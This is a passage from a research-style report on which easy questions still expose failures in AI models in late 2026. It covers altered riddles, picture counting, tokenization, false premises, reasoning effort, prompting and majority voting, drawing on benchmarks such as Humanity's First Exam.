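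Learning a famous question can cause new failures. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the answer to a familiar puzzle although the prompt had changed a key detail. The "fonder" mistake from 2022 is similar.

### Private and fresh questions

Only ten of SimpleBench's questions are public, and Artificial Analysis gave private test sets more weight in its index in September 2026 to prevent gaming. Private questions can still leak, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the questions to the company that runs the model. The company doesn't receive the answers, but its staff could easily work them out if the questions are simple.

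A benchmark with public and private parts can reveal contamination if scores on the public part rise faster than scores on the private part. For Humanity's First Exam, this comparison will be possible with models trained after November 2026. It will work better for weaker models than for the strongest. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply that it failed questions in only 11 of the 136 families, and a random selection of 28 families, the size of the public part, would include none of those 11 about 7% of the time. A perfect public score from a similar model would therefore be only weak evidence of contamination.

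Google is also collecting new questions through a public contest, announced alongside the benchmark in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). The contest runs for three weeks and offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The entries can show whether the newest models still fail easy questions, as long as evaluators test the models before the entries reach the next round of training data.

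## Which kinds of question expose failures most reliably?

In late 2026, questions about pictures expose failures in leading models more reliably than questions about text. The best evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues sorted its 136 families into four groups, and the table gives family pass^4 (16 correct answers in a row) at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Math and symbols (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Positions (27) | Vision (51) |
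|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.0% | 52.2% | 9.2% | 21.3% |

The five best models in the test average 79% on vision, 84% on positions, 86% on reasoning and 96% on math. The positions group mixes pictures with scenes described in words. The math group covers simple sums, sorting, editing strings of letters and following strict format rules.

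Sorting the families by input shows the same pattern, with lower scores on pictures than on text. The top nine models score between 83% and 97% on the 57 text families, and between 64% and 89% on the 79 families with pictures. The gap varies widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 97% on text and 89% on pictures. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's overall score and its published gap of 45.5 points imply about 95% on text and 50% on pictures, so it would look almost as reliable as GPT-6.2 Astra in a text-only test.

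The reasoning group is harder to interpret because it has only 18 families. Three models share the top score of 88.9% (16 of 18). This could happen if all three always failed a prompt in the same two families, either because those prompts are hard or because their official answers are wrong. Even for the best model, the 95% interval runs from 72% to 100%.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

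In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs by taking riddles from the internet and removing the trick from each. They gave every riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without a reasoning mode. They also tested 100 adults, who answered six riddles each on paper.

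| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Only the altered riddles are easy for people. Averaged over both kinds of riddle, the models scored 68% and the people 66%, so a test that mixed the two kinds would have hidden the difference between models and people. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. In 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave an inventive explanation when a literal one was enough.

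The proposed cause is that a model has seen the original riddle and its solution many times in training, so it gives the memorized solution to the altered version. To check this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which they could hardly have done without memorizing them.

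The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). This is good evidence for the memory explanation, because a riddle that was just easy or clearly written should have improved both scores. The finding is still a correlation, since nobody trained a model with and without the riddles.

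Many of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick, but people saw the same wording and usually took the question literally. A more serious limit is that the models had no reasoning mode and had to explain themselves in one sentence, so the 50.7% may be too low for a current model at its usual settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 91% across both kinds of riddle under these conditions.

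The Misguided Attention set, a public collection of altered puzzles, uses the same idea. In one question, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling the lever would send it towards one living person. A model that misses the word "dead" and answers the standard trolley problem will recommend pulling the lever, which would kill the living person and save nobody.

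An earlier study found the same weakness in smaller models. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, usually to make them trivial. Of five small open models, the best, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave 74 correct answers and the worst, Mistral 7B, gave 33. Leading models scored nearly perfectly on the original puzzles but much worse on the altered ones. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

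Failures of this kind still occur in late 2026. On Humanity's First Exam, they are part of the 8% of wrong answers that involved a familiar puzzle or a false premise. That figure depends on how many such prompts the test contains, so it should not be read as a failure rate. It includes errors by models running at high reasoning effort, so reasoning has not completely removed the problem.

### Extra details in simple sums

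Two papers from 2024 made small changes to easy arithmetic problems. One of them, *Alice in Wonderland*, by Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, uses questions such as: Alice has three brothers and two sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Many models of the time answered two, and the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" to describe the failures of leading models.

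The GSM-Symbolic paper tested models on school math problems with the names and numbers changed. One version also adds an irrelevant remark, such as that a few of the fruits someone picked were smaller than the rest. Models often used the remark in the calculation, for example by subtracting the small fruits. The paper suggests that they matched the problem to similar ones from training, in which every number usually matters.

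Leading models now handle simple sums well. On the seed prompts of Humanity's First Exam, the 18 models averaged 98% single-run accuracy in the math group, compared with 83% in the vision group. But only three families in the math group test basic arithmetic, and the questions differ from the 2024 ones. The result is therefore indirect evidence that the old failures are gone.

Irrelevant details still cause some trouble outside arithmetic. In one BrainBench category, unnecessary information surrounds a very simple answer. Tang found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 93% of the time in this category and GPT-4o mini 40%, with an average of 70% across eight models. The short distance in the car wash question has a similar effect, except that the distance would matter if the car didn't have to be there.

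A model can also change its answer when only the wording changes. Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested this in *FormInv* by rewording mathematical theorems, for instance changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x". Among 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 got at least one rewording wrong for 41.9%, and DeepSeek V3 for 4.7%.

Each theorem had about six rewordings. If the errors were independent, those figures would correspond to failure rates of about 9% and 1% per rewording. Theorems aren't questions that people find easy, so these rates don't apply directly to tests such as Humanity's First Exam, where seeds and variants were about equally hard.

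Thomas and Thomas also found that rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. They had GPT-4o write the rewordings, and when they audited 15 of one type, 47% had changed the meaning. They found these errors by looking for rewordings that most models got wrong even though those models had judged the original correctly. The same check found four faulty rewordings among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

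### Letters and tokens

The best-known spelling failure is the "strawberry problem", in which a chatbot miscounts a letter in "strawberry", typically finding two r's instead of three. The usual explanation is that models don't receive text as letters. The software first splits it into tokens, so "strawberry" might become "straw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each piece. The numbers don't show how the pieces are spelled. To count the r's, the model needs to have learned that "straw" contains one and "berry" contains two.

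This makes spelling an indirect task for a model, but not an impossible one. A model can write out a word one letter at a time, which usually gives each letter its own token, and then count the letters. Leading models still read text as tokens, yet they rarely fail such tasks at high reasoning effort. The math group in Humanity's First Exam includes six families on reordering or editing strings and eight on following rules for symbols. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the whole group.

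Small models still fail at simple text procedures. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures on such procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Tokenization is a poor explanation for those 42, because the model had already handled the letters or words correctly.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test. Students in a graduate AI course wrote the questions in October 2025, looking for problems that seemed easy but that leading chatbots got wrong. After cleaning, 235 questions remained. DeepSeek V4, which did particularly well on tasks involving individual characters, was right on 75% of runs. The students chose the questions to make models fail, so this result doesn't show how often DeepSeek V4 gets ordinary spelling questions wrong.

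Santelmo and colleagues suggest that tokens may partly explain the errors with characters, but they don't test this. They found that letting models run Python code helped some and hurt others. GPT-5.4's accuracy on text questions fell by 5.3 points. Models often wrote correct code but miscopied the string into it, so reproducing a string exactly can be a problem even when a program does the counting.

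### False premises

A question with a false premise takes something untrue for granted, such as an event that never happened. A good answer points this out. When a model fails to do so, it is probably because most questions in its training data have sound premises and are usually followed by answers.

Recent models do well on plain false-premise questions. On the five BrainBench questions with an embedded false premise, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly every time, while GPT-4o mini did so 7% of the time. Humanity's First Exam has only three families of questions about events that did not happen or things that do not exist, which is too few for a reliable score.

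Models are much worse at rejecting a premise when the task includes plenty of numbers to calculate with. Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks are of this kind, and even the best model avoided the trap on only about half of the prompts. That set was adversarially filtered, though, so its scores aren't directly comparable with BrainBench's.

### BrainBench's hardest categories

The eight models in BrainBench did worst in two categories, averaging 40.0% accuracy in each. In one, the questions have a hidden constraint, like the car wash question. In the other, which Tang calls the wrong vantage point, someone wants to see something that isn't visible from where they would be looking. For example, a question might ask whether a driver should check the brake lights in the mirror or have somebody stand behind the car.

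These averages include GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are much older than the other six models. Both scored 0% on hidden constraints, so the six newer models must have averaged 53%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. On wrong-vantage-point questions, GPT-4o scored 0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 was best at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored only 40%.

The next hardest questions depend on the scope of a word, such as the difference between "exactly" and "at least". The newer models did no better on these, on average, than the old ones. GPT-4o had the highest score, 60%, and GPT-4o mini the lowest, 40%, so the two old models averaged 50%. The average across all eight models was also 50.0%, so the six newer models averaged 50% too.

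Scores in this category may have stayed roughly level because the newer models have made no progress with such wording, or because some of the accepted answers are debatable. If an accepted answer is wrong, a better model would not learn to give it. Two doubtful questions out of the five in the category would be enough to hold every model near 60%.

Tang attributes most of the failures to the model giving the answer that would be right in most similar situations and overlooking the detail that makes this one different. The evidence for this is good for hidden constraints, where Li and colleagues found that models became more accurate when the misleading detail was weaker. Nobody has run a similar experiment on questions that models answer from the wrong vantage point. A model might fail those because it gives the usual answer or because it can't work out who can see what.

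### Why pictures account for most wrong answers

Claude Fable 5.2 checked the rejected answers on Humanity's First Exam for Kelly and colleagues and identified the main cause of each failure. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and the second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to the same cause.

Part of the reason is that 58% of the prompts contain a picture. But failures are also more common on those prompts. Perception errors alone caused wrong answers on about 12% of the runs with pictures. Even if every other wrong answer had come from a text prompt, only about 6% of the text runs would have been wrong.

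The 73% mostly reflects weaker models, because they made most of the errors. The five best models produced 9% of all the wrong answers, and the two weakest produced 33%. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile, though. About three quarters of its shortfall in family pass^4 comes from the vision and positions groups, which contain 57% of the families.

Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture caused 31% of wrong answers, more than any other error. Typical tasks are following an arrow to what it points at, or telling which of two objects is in front. Miscounting objects came second, at 23%.

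Counting stands out more after adjusting for the number of questions. Miscounts caused 23% of the wrong answers, though only 12 of the 136 families (9%) are about counting objects. Judgments about positions or pointers caused 31% of the errors, close to the share of families that involve them (about 28%). The comparison is rough, because a model can also miscount in a question about something else.

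In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was a near miss, meaning it was off by one or had a single wrong element. Among counting errors the share was 57% (173 of 303). The second judge was stricter and found near misses in 32% of all failures. Near misses are useful to testers because the official answer is a definite number, which makes marking simple, but they are worse for users than large errors because 11 looks as plausible as 12.

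Hidden and overlapping objects were a factor in 16% of the cases. In a bunch of keys on a ring, for example, each key covers part of the next. These cases came from only 53 prompts, so overlap seems to make certain pictures hard for many models.

### Newer tests of counting and perception

Models also did worse on questions with pictures than on text questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, which draws its questions from a different source. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 83.3% of runs with text questions and 66.9% of runs with pictures. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0% and 58.7%. Both models ran at medium reasoning effort.

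Counting was again difficult. The best of the models that accept pictures reached 57.1% on 21 counting questions (95% interval roughly 37% to 76%), and many scored between 30% and 40%. The best score on six questions about recognizing attributes and patterns was 41.7%, but six questions are too few to support any conclusion. Santelmo and colleagues had no human baseline, so it isn't certain that people find all of these pictures easy.

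Models sometimes describe the familiar version of a picture instead of the one they are given. Fascendini and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Tomer Ullman with pictures that resemble famous optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman drew the lines with different lengths, and models still reported an illusion. The question about the cowboy who leaves on Monday exposes the same kind of error in text.

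*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after it has been removed from the picture. A tester can check for this by photographing a chair with three legs or a mug without a handle. These pictures are easy to make, and a model can't easily answer questions about them from memory.

There is little evidence on how well current models read clocks, though clock reading has a reputation as a weak point. Humanity's First Exam has no category for clocks. *Lost in Time*, a study of clocks and calendars that Santelmo and colleagues cite, dates from February 2025, so the models it tested are too old to show how current ones perform.

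Scores on pictures are also changing quickly, so a picture that reliably exposes a failure today may not do so for long. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the vision group and 33.4% on positions. Claude Fable 5.2, released about two months later, scored 62.4% and 74.3%.

### How models encode pictures

A language model that accepts pictures has an extra network in front of it, called a vision encoder, which divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second step converts these lists into the same form as the model's word tokens. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the question.

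In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't affect how the picture is encoded. A person asked to count keys looks at the picture again and traces one key at a time, while the model has to find the answer in the existing encoding.

A model can answer wrongly because the encoding lacks the necessary information or because the model fails to use information that is there. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often each happens, with more than 6,000 images and questions about the color, material or shape of an object. In one example, the model calls a red traffic light green.

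A *probe*, a small program trained to read the model's internal numbers, tests whether they contain evidence for the correct answer. For the traffic light, it checks whether the visual tokens at that spot are closer to "red" than to "green" and other colors. If they are, but the model answered "green", the error counts as a failure to use the information.

A probe makes mistakes too, so the team worked out a lower limit. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence was present. The probe will find nothing in most of the remaining errors, where the evidence is missing, and it may also overlook some evidence that is there. Therefore

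P(probe finds nothing) ≥ (1 − μ) × P(probe finds nothing when the evidence is missing)

Nobody can observe the last term directly. The team estimated it by making the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and running the probe again. If the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does on the degraded pictures, then

μ ≥ 1 − P(finds nothing, original picture) / P(finds nothing, degraded picture)

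Suppose the probe finds nothing in 20% of errors on the original pictures and in 80% of errors on the degraded ones. Then at least 75% (1 − 0.2/0.8) of the errors on the original pictures are failures to use information that the model had.

An estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors were of this kind, with a lower limit of 77.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimate was 70.0%, with a lower limit of 61.0%. The team then increased the models' attention to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which supports the distinction.

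Both models are small, older and open, and the study didn't cover counting or positions, the two largest causes of error in Humanity's First Exam. A probe can also pick up patterns from its own training that the model couldn't use, so *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that probe results need to be compared with control tasks.

*Seen but Unsaid* summarizes other studies with similar findings. One found that programs reading the vision encoder's output directly did better on visual tasks than the complete model. Another, by Pang and colleagues (2026), traced miscounts to the step that turns what the model has encoded into a number word. A third linked the gap to whether the thing in the picture has a name.

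If Pang and colleagues' explanation holds for the leading models, it would fit the many answers that are off by one, since a model with roughly the right quantity would choose a neighboring number. But a single hidden key would also make the count off by one. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing how often models miscount well-spaced objects and overlapping ones. If the error rates are the same, overlap isn't the main cause.

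### Ranking the kinds of question

No test has put all these kinds of question to the same models, so any ranking depends partly on judgment. The table below gives most weight to Humanity's First Exam because its models are from late 2026. For kinds of question without a separate result in that exam, the table uses tests from earlier in the year.

Many categories are too small to rank. Humanity's First Exam has two families each for logical deduction and for cause and effect, and three each for basic arithmetic, implied meaning and events that never happened. If a model passes all three families in a category, the 95% Wilson interval for its score is 44% to 100%. Even if it passed 12 out of 12, the interval would be 76% to 100%. BrainBench's categories, with five questions each, are also too small. Humanity's First Exam also reports scores for the four broad groups rather than for each skill,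 so the order of the picture questions is based on the causes of wrong answers.

| Kind of question | Main evidence | Usefulness for exposing failures in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in pictures, especially overlapping ones | 23% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, though 9% of families are about counting | High |
| Positions, directions and paths in pictures | 31% of wrong answers in the same test | High |
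| Colors, writing and charts in pictures | Perception errors other than miscounts and positions caused 19% of wrong answers | High for most models |
| Impossible tasks with numbers to calculate | Best of 12 models avoided the trap on 54.8% of filtered prompts in July 2026 | Probably high, but not tested on the newest models |
| Hidden constraints about what must be present | Ten models averaged 73% in July 2026, and two were right every time | High for some models, low for others |
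| Familiar puzzles with a changed detail | Nine models averaged 51% with reasoning off; part of the 8% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam | High with reasoning off, uncertain with it on |
| Letters, sorting and simple sums | The five best models average 96% on the math group; GPT-6 Luna scores 30% | Largely solved by leading models, still useful for small ones |
| Plain false premises | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were right every time on five questions | Probably largely solved |
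| Wrong vantage point, scope of a word, logical deduction | Two families or five questions each | Too few questions to rank |
| Reading clocks | No category in Humanity's First Exam | Not enough recent evidence to rank |

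## Do more reasoning, better prompts or repeated answers remove the failures?

More reasoning removes many failures on text tasks such as sorting and following format rules, but few on picture tasks. A prompt fixed the car wash question in one experiment, but similar prompts rarely helped in a broader test. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer helps when a model is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. Each remedy acts on a different cause, so the failures it removes are evidence of why the model was wrong.

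### Reasoning effort

Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models on Humanity's First Exam at low reasoning effort and at the highest setting tested. The table shows family pass^4 at low effort, then at the highest setting.

| Model | Math and symbols | Vision | All families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% | 86.8% → 85.8% |
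| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% | 70.2% → 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% | 35.3% → 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% → 75.2% | 51.9% → 51.5% | 61.1% → 63.0% |

Across the 18 models, scores rose by an average of 23 points on math and symbols, 15 on positions and 4 on vision. They rose by 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions and by 1.9 on counting objects in pictures.

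Reasoning probably helps with reordering letters or checking a format rule because these tasks take several steps, which the model can write down. More text can't add detail that the vision encoder failed to capture. But this doesn't explain every result, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on vision. Some picture questions also involve steps that reasoning could help with, such as finding the third letter of each word before naming its color.

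Extra reasoning mainly made GPT-6.2 Astra more reliable on questions it could already answer some of the time. The share of failed runs fell from 5.1% to 2.2%, but pass@4 on individual prompts was 97.9% at both reasoning settings. Pass@4 falls mainly when a model gets a prompt wrong on nearly every run, so the number of such prompts hardly changed.

Some models gained nothing overall from more reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings, although it generated more than 12 times as much reasoning at the higher one. At the low setting, it already generated an average of 787 tokens of reasoning, compared with 29 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and that reasoning may have included every step these questions need. This explanation does not fit Gemini 3.8 Flash, which generated 861 tokens at low effort and still gained 17 points from more reasoning.

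Most of the gain from reasoning can come at low effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

Eight of the 18 models scored lower on vision at the highest effort setting. Seven of them fell by less than five points, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell by 14. The margin of error on its score at that setting is about 13 points, so chance may explain part of the drop.

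Extended thinking also had a small effect on BrainBench, where Tang tested two models with and without it. GPT-5.4 improved from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3%, gains of 10 and 9 correct answers out of 300. Both improved most on questions about what someone means by a remark, such as a hint or sarcasm.

In some categories, thinking lowered the score. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on the scope of words such as "exactly". Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox" and suggests that thinking led the models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. The evidence is weak because each category appears to have only 15 answers per model, so these drops amount to four and three answers. GPT-5.4 also gained 13.3 points on the scope questions, where Claude Opus 4.6's score fell.

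### A prompt that fixed the car wash question

Jo tested which parts of a prompt would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommend driving to the car wash. One part was STAR, a template people use to prepare for job interviews. It asks the model to state the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo ran each combination of parts 20 times.

| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
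| "You are an expert advisor" role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR template | 17 of 20 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The template helped much more than the facts. Jo attributes this to the "task" step, which makes the model write down the purpose of the trip before it chooses. With the role and template, the task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written about moving the car, "drive" becomes a more likely conclusion.

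In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo then tried the template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template in only the short prompt, the model was right on 100 of 100 runs, so its failure rate there is probably below 3%. Jo also put the template inside the prompt of a working interview coaching app, which had more than 60 lines of instructions. Accuracy fell to 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

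Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the model began with "Walk", worked through the template, identified that the car had to be there and finally recommended driving.

That trial doesn't seem typical. Under the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't finding the constraint too late. The long prompt also included instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and to act as a job candidate. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the failures.

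Jo didn't run Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so it's unclear how much the template contributed to that model's 100 correct answers. Neither experiment included a question where walking was the right answer, so the template may simply have made the models favor driving.

### Does the prompt help, or does it make the model more cautious?

Suppose a model recommends driving on 60% of runs when the trip needs a car and on 10% when it doesn't. A new prompt raises these rates to 90% and 40%. Accuracy on trips that need a car has risen by 30 points, but the difference between the two rates, called selectivity in paired scoring, is still 0.5. The prompt has made the model more likely to recommend driving on both kinds of trip, but no better at telling when a car is necessary.

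Li and colleagues looked for this effect using CORE-100, their set of paired questions. They tried three prompts on four models, for 12 comparisons, and fixed the analysis in advance. In one prompt, they asked the model to think step by step. In another, they asked it to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met, and in the third, to break the goal into steps or resources.

Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from 0.843. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

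Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 more cautious. Its accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points when the constraint applied, but when the constraint was absent, the model followed it anyway 4.9 points more often. A test that included only questions where the constraint applied would have shown only the tiny improvement.

A fourth prompt, which the team analyzed separately, had a much larger effect. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 followed absent constraints 31 points more often and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, but its accuracy on constrained questions barely changed.

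An average gain over mixed questions can also hide a loss on the questions that matter. On the team's earlier benchmark, HOB, asking Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly on all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. The gain came from questions without the constraint. On questions with the constraint, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

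Jo's success on one question doesn't contradict these results, because a prompt can fix a particular failure and barely change an average over 100 scenarios. For GPT-5.4, however, a fix for failures like the one on the car wash question would have shown up in the average. Almost all its errors on constrained questions came from the 16 scenarios where, as in that question, something has to be present. Fixing all those errors would have raised its accuracy by about 8 points, but none of the three prompts raised it by more than half a point.

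The answer format may have made the prompts less effective. Models had to give their choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason separately first would have had to answer before following the instruction to think. Li and colleagues also tested only one wording of each prompt.

Stating the missing fact in the question helped models more if they tended to overlook it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference, so the gain came from the fact itself. This remedy is of limited use to users, because someone who knows which fact to add probably doesn't need to ask the question.

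### Taking a vote

Another remedy is to run the same question several times and use the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency* or majority voting. With five runs and two possible answers, the vote is right if at least three runs are right. If each run is independently right with probability p, the chance of a correct vote is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.8, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94%.

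| Accuracy on one run | Accuracy of a five-run vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.9% |

In Opper's car wash test, GLM-5 answered correctly in 8 of 10 runs and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in 4 of 10. If those were their true rates, taking the majority vote of five answers would raise GLM-5's accuracy to 94% and lower Sonar Pro's to 32%. Voting would not help a model that always recommends walking, which is the wrong answer.

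Voting would raise GLM-5's chance of four correct answers in a row from 41% to 79%, using five times the compute. Voting improves reliability when a model is usually right, but it makes frequent errors even more frequent.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model counts the mugs in a picture correctly on 40% of runs, and the other 60% are divided equally among six wrong numbers. The most common answer in five runs, with ties broken at random, is then correct about 60% of the time. If all the wrong runs give the same number, it is correct only 32% of the time.

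*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that a model's wrong answers tend to agree with each other more often when it reasons. The study ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, eight times per problem, on five sets of math and other academic questions. Agreement between wrong answers rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one math set, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same problem matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on.

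This makes voting less useful on the problems that remain difficult, but reasoning also leaves fewer of them. With reasoning, the share of problems that the models got right on fewer than half their runs fell from 37% to 14%. On the main math set, voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tested 280 combinations of model, dataset and method for giving more weight to confident answers, and none reliably beat a simple vote.

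Voting had a larger effect on older models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that the original version of the method raised scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 17.9 points. On difficult science questions, voting can make a correct answer less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, and Althoubi reports that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for one and 66% for the other.

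A five-run vote would change GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on Humanity's First Exam by less than 0.1 percentage points at its highest reasoning effort, because nearly all its remaining failures are consistent across runs. At low effort it has more intermittent failures, so voting could help more, but extra reasoning removes most of them.

Disagreement between runs can also flag a question for a person to check, but it misses consistent failures. In a 2025 study that Althoubi summarizes, Tan and colleagues tested a measure of disagreement as a way to detect errors. For errors that varied between runs, the measure ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88% of the time. When all 15 extra runs repeated the same wrong answer, the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance.

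### Code and image cropping

A short program can count letters or sort a list without error, so letting a model run code should help with such tasks. The model still has to copy the right input into the program, which models often failed to do on Blind-Spots-Bench. Counting objects in a picture is harder to do with code, because the program first has to find the objects. Kelly and colleagues tested models without any tools, so a chatbot that can run code or crop images may score higher or lower than those models did.

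In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested cropping, which gives a model a second look at part of a picture, on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On V*, a test about small details in large images, the models scored between 91% and 95% when given an enlarged crop of the right area. Without the crop, they scored between 48% and 59% on heavily reduced images, and the two Qwen models scored between 79% and 84% on full-resolution ones.

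A crop could help by restoring detail lost when the software shrank the picture, by removing distracting surroundings, or by giving the same area more visual tokens. To separate these explanations, Ge and colleagues took failures that a crop had fixed and changed only what the model saw on the second look. In one condition, they enlarged the pixels the model had already received, which adds tokens but no new detail.

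Even when the first image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, this fixed between 47% and 73% of those failures. Enlarging a random area of the same size fixed only 1% to 3%. Most of the failures therefore came from how the model had encoded the detail, and encoding the same pixels more finely was enough to fix them. This fits the small effect of reasoning effort on vision, since generating more text doesn't change how the image is encoded.

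The researchers gave the models the correct area to enlarge. In ordinary use, a model has to find that area itself and may crop the wrong part. Enlarging a picture also can't reveal a key that is hidden behind another key.

Cropping also turned between 3 and 53 correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, test and resolution. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting corrected answers and new errors separately. In its tests on competition math, models used programs to overrule a majority vote, and similar gains in accuracy came with different numbers of new errors. Users who had been getting the right answer would notice these errors even if the average score had improved.

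## Do failures on easy questions predict failures in real use?

Failures on easy questions can indicate which kinds of task a model may get wrong at work, but they poorly predict how often it will fail. The argument for a closer link is that ordinary work contains many simple steps. To process an expense claim, for example, a model has to read the amounts on photographed receipts, copy them into a form, add them up and compare the total with a limit. A mistake in any step can make the result wrong.

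If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 98% each, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Failure rate per step | 20 steps all succeed | 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |

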